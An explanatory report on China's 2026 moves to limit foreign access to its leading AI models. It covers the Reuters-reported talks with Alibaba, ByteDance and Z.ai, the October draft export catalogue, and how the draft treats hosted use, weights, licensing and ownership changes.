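# China's plans to restrict foreign access to its most advanced AI models

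## Chinese AI models abroad and China's technology export rules

China's government is considering whether and how to limit foreign use of the country's most capable artificial intelligence models. In July 2026, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had spent the past month discussing such limits with leading technology companies (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or licenses (Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, MOFCOM, 2026). They took public comments until 15 November and had not issued a final version by early December. However, since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies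 with MOFCOM before making them.

### How a model reaches its users

How much a restriction can achieve depends on how the model reaches its users. GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, is a useful example because foreigners can access it through every existing channel.

GLM-5.2 consists of numbers called weights, stored in files. Z.ai set the weights through training, in which a program has the model predict what comes next in a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model without Z.ai's help.

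GLM-5.3 Flash, a later and smaller model in the same family, has 320 billion of these numbers, also called parameters. At two bytes per number, the format that the research firm SemiAnalysis lists for GLM-5.2, its files would take up about 640 gigabytes and fit on a single portable drive. An ordinary laptop couldn't run the model, but a company could run it on a rented server with several AI chips.

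GLM-5.2 reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To write each token, the model calculates a probability for all 154,880 tokens in its vocabulary, and a program selects one. This repeats until the answer is complete. Developers bill by the token. Z.ai's price was $1.40 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.40 per million tokens it writes, according to The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*. Programming can take many tokens. The successor model, GLM-5.3, wrote roughly 75,000 per task on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That much output would cost 33 cents at GLM-5.2's price.

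A software company in Berlin, for example, could use GLM-5.2 in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on Z.ai's servers and the company sends requests through an app, a website or an API (a connection between one piece of software and another). Z.ai handles every request and can close the account. With local deployment, the company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, or pays a cloud provider to do so. Z.ai plays no part after the download and has no technical way to stop the company from using the model.

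The Berlin company has this choice because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and adapt it. Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people use, change and resell the material almost without conditions. With a closed model the developer keeps the weights, and customers get hosted access or nothing. (Officials and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Strictly, that would also require the code and data behind the training, which most developers keep to themselves.)

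Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, so customers could use the model only through a service. It published the weights in late August 2026; noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian analysis of the release, gives the date as 25 August and describes the licence as close to MIT, apart from one clause with a threshold of 10 billion dollars. Beijing could have kept the weights in China by instructing Z.ai before the release, but an instruction after it could have affected only later models.

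### The companies and their models

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created the video app TikTok, makes Doubao. Reuters described Qwen and Doubao as two of the most widely used AI models in China. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller companies whose main business is AI models. Z.ai makes the GLM family, Moonshot makes Kimi, and DeepSeek sells models under its own name.

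Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both open and closed models, as The Straits Times noted in July 2026. In 2025, Alibaba released the weights for much of its Qwen3 family but offered the largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed that year and released a smaller model, Seed-OSS, for download. DeepSeek and Moonshot went further and released the weights of their leading models at the time, R1 and Kimi K2. Z.ai's open-weight models from 2026 include GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

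The largest Chinese models are much larger than GLM-5.3 Flash. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up over 4 terabytes. Few organisations outside the cloud industry would want to run one themselves, even with the weights freely available, so what matters in practice to most customers is who hosts it.

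Foreign demand for Chinese models grew rapidly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek reported mathematics and programming scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models. DeepSeek charged far less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1. It also published the weights under the MIT licence, so foreign companies could run R1 without sending their data to servers in China. Reuters attributes the spread of Chinese models since then to low cost and rising capability, and the price gap has lasted. The Executive Brief, citing VentureBeat, put the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens at $5.80 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

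Some foreign users do not know whose model they are using. GLM-5.3 Flash first appeared under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. It became popular there before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own.

### The export catalogue

The ministries now want to extend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law. Article 20 of the law lets the department responsible for foreign trade draw up, adjust and publish such a catalogue together with other departments, according to the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview text from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export set out the procedure.

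The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which need an export licence. Under the regulations, an exporter of restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent before opening substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for the licence once the contract is signed. Officials therefore learn of a deal before its terms are settled and can stop it at either step.

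The July 2025 edition is available in English as the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It has 23 prohibited and 109 restricted entries. The prohibited entries include the manufacture of Xuan paper (a soft paper for calligraphy), the breeding of silkworms, the encryption of China's BeiDou satellite navigation system and certain kinds of gene editing in human embryos. The restricted entries include hybrid seed, drones, laser radar and the restoration of ancient bronzes.

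Each entry has a code that ends in "X" if the technology is restricted and "J" if it is prohibited. In 086501X, the most important entry for the history of software controls, "08" is the year the ministries announced the technology's inclusion, "65" stands for the software industry and "01" is a running number. Below the code and a general name, the entry lists "control points", which define the part of the technology that the control covers. Some control points give figures to the decimal, while others consist of a phrase such as "trusted computing technology", and the exporter has to work out what falls under it.

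The catalogue also sets out the grounds on which the ministries may list a technology: national security, the public interest or public morality; the protection of health, life or the environment; the requirements of other Chinese laws; and China's treaty obligations. These grounds are practically the same for banned technologies as for those that need an export licence, so a company cannot use them to predict which rule will apply to its technology. That depends on how serious the ministries judge the danger to be.

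The ministries published the first catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. The last revision was small. According to CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, it added one technology, the preparation of battery cathode materials, changed an entry on metal processing and removed three entries on building techniques. The translators at CSET took the addition of battery technology as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. That reasoning would fit AI less well, because Chinese developers are strong but the best American models are still ahead.

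The ministry's spokesperson called the October 2026 proposal routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country. The procedure is established, but revisions now come faster. Twelve years passed between the second edition and the third, and only fifteen months between the July 2025 revision and the current draft. The scale is also new, with 40 technologies proposed at once across AI, biomedicine and solar power.

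Numerical limits in a list like this soon become obsolete. One restricted entry covers the network systems of supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single AI chip now exceeds that rate in the low-precision arithmetic that language models use. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the list. For AI, it would have to do so much more often than it has until now.

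China's technology export control list covered software well before the current dispute. Its restricted class includes methods for discovering software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code, under an entry whose code dates it to 2020. Entry 086501X includes speech recognition and synthesis for Chinese and minority languages, AI interfaces for those languages, automatic exam marking, and machine translation from Chinese above a set quality score. Most of these are tools for a particular language or task, and none amounts to a control on general-purpose language models.

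### The TikTok precedent

The eighteenth control point of 086501X, which covers technology for pushing personalised information to users, made the catalogue known outside trade law. In August 2020 the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and several US companies were negotiating to buy it. TikTok's main asset was its recommendation algorithm, which uses each user's behaviour to choose the next video. On 28 August, during the talks, the two Chinese ministries issued a revised catalogue that restricted the export of this kind of technology.

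CSET's translation lists the parts of that technology: learning what a user likes, detecting changes in those preferences as they happen, modelling the features of the content, matching content to preferences, and the large-scale computing that supports these tasks in real time. The list closely describes a recommendation system like TikTok's without naming TikTok or ByteDance. ByteDance said within days that it would comply. From then on, ByteDance could not hand over the algorithm without a licence from Beijing, even if the US government ordered a sale. The Ministry of Commerce repeated in March 2023 that a sale of TikTok would involve a technology export and need official approval. In September 2025 the two governments announced a framework for TikTok's American business, and Chinese officials described an arrangement in which ByteDance would license the algorithm.

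The episode matters for AI models because it established that China will treat software as an exportable technology, and that its ministries can target one company's product without naming it by writing an entry that describes what the system does. The control applied only to a transfer of the algorithm itself, so Americans kept watching the videos it selected without anyone needing an export licence. The October draft draws a similar line for language models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs.

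Withholding an export licence was enough to keep the system that ran TikTok's feed in ByteDance's hands, because ByteDance had never released it. This would not work for R1 and GLM-5.2, since their developers have already released the weights for anyone to download and a licence requirement cannot retrieve the copies.

### The ministry and the state planner

The Ministry of Commerce administers China's export controls. It maintains the catalogue jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology and runs the online platform where companies must now register transfers. It also led the meetings with AI companies that Reuters reported in July.

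Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, also attended those meetings. In its most visible recent action on AI, the commission ordered Meta in April 2026 to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Export licences alone would leave a gap, because a foreign company that buys a start-up also acquires its technology and engineers.

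The same company can be subject to both kinds of control. The Straits Times also carried a Reuters report that the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Reuters attributed this to anonymous sources, and Manus did not respond to its requests for comment.

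## The Ministry of Commerce's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

Reuters published its story on Tuesday, 7 July 2026. Nearly everything in it about the meetings came from three anonymous people who knew of the discussions and were not authorized to speak to the press. All three said that officials had met large technology companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Most of the details came from only one or two of them. The source counts below are from the version of the story in The Straits Times.

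| Claim | Number of people behind it |
|---|---|
| Officials and companies discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part | Three |
| The discussions covered both closed models and more open ones | Two |
| The scope was still under discussion, and the limits might apply only to future models | Two |
| Officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China | Two |
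| Leaking or stealing proprietary AI technology might become an offence under national security law | One |
| New measures might restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups | One (the same person) |

Even the claims attributed to three people only describe what was said in the talks. A participant can confirm that an official raised an idea but may not know whether the ministry intends to act on it. Reuters didn't disclose whether its sources worked for the government or for the companies. This matters because a company's representative would hear the officials' questions but probably not what they settled among themselves afterwards. The two claims at the bottom of the table are the weakest, because only one person reported them and the official may just have been thinking aloud.

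Reuters could not find out how the limits would work, when they would start or whether they would come at all. Limiting "access" could mean closing foreign accounts for hosted models or no longer releasing weights. Stopping releases would not affect the copies of GLM-5.2 that foreign companies already had. Nothing in the July story shows which measure the officials had in mind, or whether they had distinguished between the two.

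The Ministry of Commerce, the state planning agency and the three companies did not answer Reuters' questions. The ministries published their first text on the subject, the October draft, about fourteen weeks later.

Some of the uncertainty got lost as other outlets retold the story. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, published the same day, listed Qwen, Doubao and GLM-5.2 among the models that the plans would catch. Reuters had mentioned them only as examples of what the three companies make, and GLM-5.2 was already out, so it would escape any limit that applied only to future models. (TNW did also tell its readers that officials had decided nothing.)

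### Consultation, draft and rule

Headlines about a government "weighing" or "considering" a measure can describe anything from a single meeting to a finished text awaiting signature. It helps to separate three stages. In a consultation, officials ask people they have chosen, usually in private, what a measure might look like and what it would do. There is no public text, nothing is binding, and officials can drop the idea without an announcement. A draft is published with a deadline for comments, so outsiders can read the exact wording, but the ministries can still change or abandon it. A rule is a final text with an effective date, from which any company that ignores it is breaking the law.

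The June and July meetings were a consultation. The catalogue revision of 16 October is a draft.

Pre-export registration is already required, but the list of AI technologies it covers is still a draft, so a company may have to register the transfer of something that the ministries later decide not to control. The stated purpose is to let officials know early what companies want to export, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The account reported that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

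### The legal experts' three tiers

Reuters couldn't learn how the limits might work, but it cited a May discussion among legal experts about regulating open-source AI as a possible hint. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, had published a summary of the discussion. Reuters said the participants proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models.

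*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, traces the scheme to Chen Bing of Nankai University, a participant in the roundtable that the court's Intellectual Property Court had convened. Under Chen's proposal, developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file with the regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would come under export controls. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, though developers might open some of it within strict limits.

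Chen put frontier technology in the middle tier, while Reuters' short version used the word "frontier" for the top one. The difference matters a good deal for the companies. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 were in Chen's middle tier, for example, Moonshot could release it after a security assessment and perhaps with an export licence. In the top tier, as Reuters described it, the model would stay in China. Chen's categories, as Cheung and Wang report them, are also too loose to settle where a particular model belongs, because they contain no figure for size, computing power or test scores.

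The roundtable also covered the case for open models. Gu Lingyun, of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology, voiced the common worry that nobody can recall weights after their release, but also called open weights a form of digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Cheung and Wang explain the reasoning as follows. A foreign provider of a closed model can cut off its Chinese users at any time, whereas a ministry or a bank that holds the weights can run the model offline on confidential data.

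Chinese scholars had been discussing tiered regulation for some years before Chen took it up. Cheung and Wang cite several of them, including Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence". The text is an academy research project that neither the legislature nor the cabinet asked for, though foreigners could easily mistake it for a bill. Its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Chen's scheme was likewise one scholar's suggestion, although a court convened the meeting and a court journal printed the summary. The Ministry of Commerce did not put it forward.

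Most outlets' first reports correctly attributed the tiers to legal scholars. TNW credited a panel of them, as did Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, on the German technology site heise, which kept the tiers separate from the ministry's meetings. Condensed accounts tend to blur that distinction. *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, in the newsletter Gradient Flow, called the scheme unofficial but, in the same sentence, used its lowest and highest tiers to mark the range of options. A reader would conclude that the ministry was considering those options, which nobody had reported. Cheung and Wang open their summary with the claim that Beijing is "converging on" tiered governance, but their conclusion describes it as a conversation among legal scholars and in Party media. The conclusion is the safer reading, though they have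 some evidence of official sympathy, since by late July 玉渊谭天 was explaining the logic of the tiers to a general audience.

The Supreme People's Court addressed a different problem, open-source developers' liability for damages, in an opinion on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026. Developers who give away code modules free of charge and publicly explain their functions and safety risks may escape liability if somebody else uses the modules to infringe a person's rights. The lawyer You Yunting (2026), in *最高院出台新规*, compared this with the licences of leading Chinese models. He found that the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 disclaim all responsibility in a few lines and describe neither functions nor risks, so their developers might not qualify. The court's term "code modules" also leaves some doubt about whether model weights are covered. The passage he quotes does not set out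 tiers, and if anything it gives developers a reason to keep releasing models, provided they disclose more about them.

As far as is known, the three companies have not publicly discussed their meetings with the ministry, but Liu Dayiheng, a senior engineer who leads the work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, has criticised the idea of tiers. He spoke on 3 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, while the ministries were still taking comments on the October draft. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, records the discussion. Liu was responding to a proposal, which he did not attribute to anyone, to sort models into three classes, with free access to the weak ones, conditional access to those in the middle and restricted access to the strong ones.

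Liu objected that a classification can only reflect what people know about a model when they classify it. He argued that they may be underestimating today's open models, and that in a few years new methods of post-training (the further training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text) could bring out undiscovered abilities in the same weights. A model that a regulator had approved as weak might then turn out to be strong, after copies had spread widely. Liu concluded that tiers would not solve the underlying problem and that governments should look beyond the model itself to laws and industry norms.

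This is a good argument against relying on tiers, but it doesn't clearly favour openness. A cautious official could accept it and still put more models in the strict class, because later training might make them more capable. Liu himself granted that open models carry extra risks. The developer can't repair them remotely after release, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. He also has a stake in the outcome, since Alibaba has released more than 470 Qwen models.

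### From the meetings to the October draft

Ten days after the Reuters story, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that open source and sharing should be encouraged. Some observers thought this settled the question, but Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He noted that the second of Xi's four points called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. He concluded in mid-August that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet worked out how to balance them.

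Meanwhile, companies kept releasing their best models. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 in late August. Alibaba had offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, but it resumed releasing weights for its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. Gradient Flow had suggested that the first real sign of a restriction would be in how the big Chinese developers released their next models, and there was no such sign by the end of the summer. Webster thinks Beijing could have stopped these releases by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not regard the risk from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 as unacceptable.

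Alibaba's decision to open Qwen 3.8-Max is stronger evidence about government pressure than a decision to keep it closed would have been. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it has its own reasons to want customers on its servers. Webster considers this the most likely explanation for what the company did with Qwen 3.6.

On 23 October, a week after the draft came out, 玉渊谭天 gave an account of how the ministries had written it. Officials began preparing the text in the first half of 2026 and had research institutes, industry bodies and leading AI companies assess it in depth before publication. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part, compared the published text with a first draft from a few months earlier. They said officials had kept adjusting the control points of some AI entries to follow developments in the industry, and the published text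 reflected many of the concerns and suggestions companies had raised in meetings. According to the account, the companies were now more concerned with whether clearer guidance on applying the rules would follow.

The account from 玉渊谭天, which has no reason to help Reuters, supports Reuters' central claim that officials consulted leading AI companies about controls before publishing anything. The dates also fit. If drafting had begun by the end of June, officials were probably already working on a text when Reuters reported that it was unclear whether limits would ever come, so Reuters may have understated how far the plans had advanced. Some of the meetings in the two accounts were probably the same, though 玉渊谭天 doesn't date them or list who attended.

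The account is limited evidence of the companies' influence. 玉渊谭天 wrote it to calm talk of a Chinese "AI ban", and describing a ministry that listens to business suits that purpose. The article names two participants, which Reuters could not do, but it doesn't give an example of a control point that changed or identify any company that asked for a change. The companies would have had good reason to argue for leaving hosted access alone and for easy licences for open releases, and the published draft includes both. It is not publicly known whether the first version did too.

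The draft only partly matches the more specific claims from July. Two of Reuters' sources had said that the talks covered open as well as closed models. The draft covers both, but open releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry is supposed to grant almost on request. This is milder than Chen's middle tier, which includes a security assessment. The claim that limits might apply only to future models is fairly accurate for open models, since the ministries propose to exempt technology already in the public domain. They propose no such exemption for an existing closed model whose developer wants to send the weights abroad.

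The headline phrase "overseas access" has turned out to be the least accurate part of the story. Under the draft, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through an app or an API. Officials may have floated a limit on hosted use in June and dropped it after hearing from the companies, or the sources may have used "access" loosely to mean "export". The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation, but if officials did consider such a limit, they could revive it after a serious incident.

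The October draft can't confirm or refute the claims about penalties for leaks and limits on funding, which both came from one person. A list of controlled technologies can't create a criminal offence or decide who may invest in a start-up. Both ideas resemble steps Beijing had already taken by July. At the end of May, according to Knobloch, the government extended exit restrictions to AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in early June it tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. An official who wanted to go further could plausibly have suggested both ideas at the meetings, but so far only Reuters' one source has said that anyone did.

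## What counts as exporting a model

"Foreign access" to a Chinese AI model can mean at least four things. Foreign users can use the model on a provider's servers or run a copy on their own computers. A foreign company might also license the underlying technology, such as a training method, and build its own model with it. Finally, a foreign investor can buy the company that owns the model and so gain control of it, even if all the files and engineers stay in China.

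Foreigners can gain access to a model through hosted use, exported weights, licences or ownership, and a rule against one of these does little about the others. If ByteDance closed every foreign account, it could still license its training methods to a foreign company, and a ban on exporting weights would not stop a foreign takeover. The Chinese ministries' October announcement covered weights, licences and ownership, but not hosted use.

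### What the ministries proposed

Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. MOFCOM groups the AI technologies under large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves), computing clusters (large numbers of AI chips working as one machine) and information processing. Fourteen of the 40 technologies would go into the prohibited class and 26 into the restricted class, according to the spokesperson's answers in 央视新闻.

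Some of the 14 proposed export bans cover technologies outside AI, such as the production of perovskite solar modules and the genetic modification of pathogens, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In AI, the bans would cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The restricted class would include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, identifying speakers by their voices, and some chip designs.

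Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher on the machinery industry, told Global Times that the ministries had prohibited "core" large models and restricted "important" ones. As the newspaper describes the entries, the ban on large models depends on the data used to train them rather than how capable they are. Moonshot could therefore train a much stronger model than Kimi K3 without falling under the ban, provided it used no sensitive state data. Whether that model was restricted would depend mainly on technical thresholds, which the ministry says it has set for most of the listed technologies.

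It is less clear whether the entry covers general-purpose models that can write malicious code, as most strong programming models can to some extent. The entry's name suggests a system built for that purpose. But the spokesperson justified the entry by the damage such technology could do to critical systems, and a general-purpose model could do the same damage.

The ministries took comments by email, fax and letter until 15 November, and asked specifically about the scope of the list, the technical indicators, the controls and the proposed easing. Comments went to MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control. For the previous large revision, the ministry's notice of 30 December 2022 had directed comments to its department for trade in services. The ministry may simply have reorganised its offices, but the list has moved from an office responsible for promoting trade to one responsible for security.

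### The ministry's test

In the interview published in 央视新闻, the spokesperson said that selling a model abroad would count as exporting technology if the sale moved restricted technology out of China. The spokesperson applied this test to the common ways of doing business. The table combines those answers with the ministries' rules for public and prohibited technology.

| How the model or technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
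|---|---|
| Calls through an API | Outside the controls |
| Use through an app or a website | Outside the controls |
| Software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet) | Outside the controls |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A new open release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
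| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Inside the controls, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Restricted model on somebody else's servers abroad | Inside the controls; ordinary licence |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

The ministry's phrase for deployment abroad, 海外本地化部署, is broader than local deployment in the usual sense. It includes deployment on servers outside China that the developer runs itself.

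API access is the clearest case of using a model without exporting the technology, because foreign customers never receive the weights. The ministry treats manufactured goods in a similar way. It would control certain methods of making solar cells but not the cells themselves, and the text a model writes is more like the cells than the methods.

Governments can decide whether their export controls cover remote access to a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department treated remote API access to certain advanced models as a controlled "release", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

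Light on-device versions fit the test less well, because a phone maker that installs a small Chinese model on its handsets sends a copy of the weights out of China with every phone it exports. The spokesperson listed the exception without giving a reason. Officials may think a model small enough for a phone reveals little about a developer's best work, or they may regard it as part of a finished product. Disputes are likely over larger on-device models, because the published answers give no maximum size. For example, a company might reasonably argue either way about whether a model on a powerful workstation is "light".

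An automatic licence also differs from an exemption because the developer still has to apply, so the ministry learns what is leaving and where it is going. The easier procedure would apply to deployment on a company's own cloud, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson justified including a company's own cloud by saying the risk there is "relatively controllable". The developer keeps the weights on machines it runs and can delete them, which it could not do on a customer's machines.

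The spokesperson gave the assurance about APIs and apps for models in the *restricted* class and did not mention hosted use of models that contain prohibited technology. By the ministry's test, an API call to such a model would not count as an export either, because the weights would stay in China. It is hard to imagine the government letting foreigners use an agent built for national defence, but it would probably need another rule to stop them.

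China also has export controls outside the catalogue. *AI 企业出海（三）*, written in April 2026 by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes two parallel systems that only partly overlap. The catalogue falls under the Foreign Trade Law, while the Export Control Law covers "dual-use" goods, technology and services, which have both civilian and military uses. CSET's *China Export Control Catalog July 2025* counts the catalogue and two dual-use lists as China's three main lists of controlled exports. A developer whose model falls outside the October draft therefore still has to check the dual-use rules.

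### Registration since 16 October

The test and the licences will apply only when a final catalogue takes effect. Pre-export registration has applied since the day of the announcement and will last until then. Under the announcement on MOFCOM's website, an exporter of a listed technology must register before doing any of the following:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
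- licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
- letting the ownership or actual control of technology held in China pass to a foreign entity;
- exporting in any other way for which the ministry has expressly required registration, by a notice or similar means.

The last item lets the ministry extend the registration duty without revising the announcement. The duty also covers exports already under way, so a company that signed a deal in the summer and has not finished delivering must register it.

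The exporter fills in a form on the ministry's online platform, giving basic details about itself and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. One form can cover several technologies if they go to the same recipient at the same time, but otherwise each export needs its own. After some months the ministry should have a fairly detailed record of who abroad is buying Chinese AI technology and for what, which it could use to decide how strict the final list should be.

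Exporters must notify the government by registering, but the announcement does not require them to wait for approval and names no penalty for failing to register. The requirement covers everything on the draft list, including technologies the ministries intend to ban. As worded, the announcement would let a company register the export of one of these technologies and go ahead, as long as the current catalogue did not already restrict it. Few companies are likely to risk this, because registering would alert the ministry in advance, and officials showed in the Manus case that they will undo a finished deal.

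Exporters have to interpret the draft themselves to decide whether the duty covers them, though the spokesperson invited those with difficulties to consult the two ministries. Filling in a form takes little effort, while failing to register when required could damage relations with the ministry that will later decide on the company's licences, so cautious companies will probably register more than they need to. The early registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax, which 玉渊谭天 reported, may be examples. They included open releases, which the announcement does not list as a trigger, although publishing weights under an open licence does permit people abroad to use them.

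Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics expected that fully assessing the announcement's scope would take time, and said that an export control is usually not an export ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). In the same article, Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the BZW Law Firm, warned that the duty goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and corporate transactions. Peng was mainly concerned with drug companies, but the same triggers apply to AI.

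### Four cases

**An American developer calls Qwen through an API.** Suppose a programmer in Ohio writes software that sends requests to a Qwen model on Alibaba's servers in China. The draft would not restrict this even if the model were in the restricted class, and neither side currently has to register anything. To answer the same requests from a data centre outside China, Alibaba would first have to copy the weights there, and for a restricted model that copy is an export. The exemption for API calls covers the customer's requests but probably not this transfer, because the spokesperson dealt with deployment abroad separately.

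**A Chinese developer runs its model on its own cloud in Singapore.** The weights have left China, so a restricted model would need a licence. The developer could expect an automatic one if the cloud counts as its own. A data centre that Alibaba owned and ran would clearly count. A smaller developer such as Moonshot might prefer to rent servers from an American or Singaporean provider, in which case it would control the software but not own the building or the hardware. The spokesperson did not say whether that counts as the developer's own cloud. If it doesn't, the smaller developer would need an ordinary licence for something its larger rival could do almost immediately. It could instead serve foreign customers from China, but responses would be slower and some customers don't want their data to go there.

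**A bank in the Gulf installs restricted weights in its own data centre.** This is the clearest example of an export under the draft. The bank would hold a copy that the Chinese developer could not supervise or take back, so the easier treatment for the developer's own cloud would not apply. The developer would need an ordinary licence, and the existing regulations would require it to approach the authorities before starting substantive negotiations with the bank. If the technology is on the draft list, the developer must already register the deal as a licence for use abroad and give the bank's details, the purpose and the expected price.

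The bank can avoid all this if the weights are already public, as those of GLM-5.2 are. The licence would matter for a closed model or a private version of an open one. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further for the bank's business, the public could not download the result, and Z.ai would have to check whether the added training included anything on the list. Hosted access would be a poor substitute for a bank that wants to run the model locally to keep its customers' data in the building.

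**A start-up moves its ownership abroad.** The founders of a Beijing AI company might set up a parent company in Singapore and transfer their shares to it, while the engineers and the weights stay in Beijing. If the start-up holds a listed technology, it must register the move, because a foreign entity would gain control of technology held in China. Under the registration duty, this change of control counts as an export even though no file has crossed the border, so the ministry's test about technology moving out of China is a poor guide here.

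The rules are less clear when founders move the parent company abroad but keep their Chinese citizenship and all their votes. They might argue that the same people still control the technology. The announcement refers to control passing to a foreign "entity", which suggests that the parent company's location counts but does not settle the point. The published answers also do not explain whether such a move would require a licence once registration ends. Officials seem likely to keep examining these moves. The Han Kun lawyers observed that since 2025 regulators had increasingly looked beyond the formal structure of deals involving core AI technology, and had examined more than changes of ownership.

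### How the draft compares with July's reports

A second report in July, in the Financial Times, was closer to the October draft than the Reuters story had been. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two people involved in the discussions told the newspaper that MOFCOM was considering limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreign users download model weights. Overseas customers would still be able to use the models as a service. The talks therefore already distinguished between holding a model and using one in July, or at least these two people understood them that way.

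The Financial Times' sources were right about hosted use, but the draft restricts downloads less than they suggested. The ministries reserved the stricter treatment for private transfers, such as the installation in the Gulf bank. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported on 22 July that the controls could limit how Chinese technology reached users around the world.

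The ownership trigger also matches a goal in the July report, in which the Financial Times' sources described officials who wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and its star start-ups. Registration should let the ministry learn of such a purchase before it closes, though it does not prevent one. Companies had to start registering on the day the draft came out, which neither newspaper's sources appear to have predicted. This has been the only immediate change in companies' obligations.

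In July, Gradient Flow advised businesses that depended on Chinese models to stop assuming that every future release would appear worldwide, at once and with downloadable weights, and to keep a backup provider in mind. The draft makes this advice less urgent, but it is still sensible. The ministries have proposed to approve open releases almost automatically, but they would also be creating a licence that they could later make harder to get.

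### No final catalogue yet

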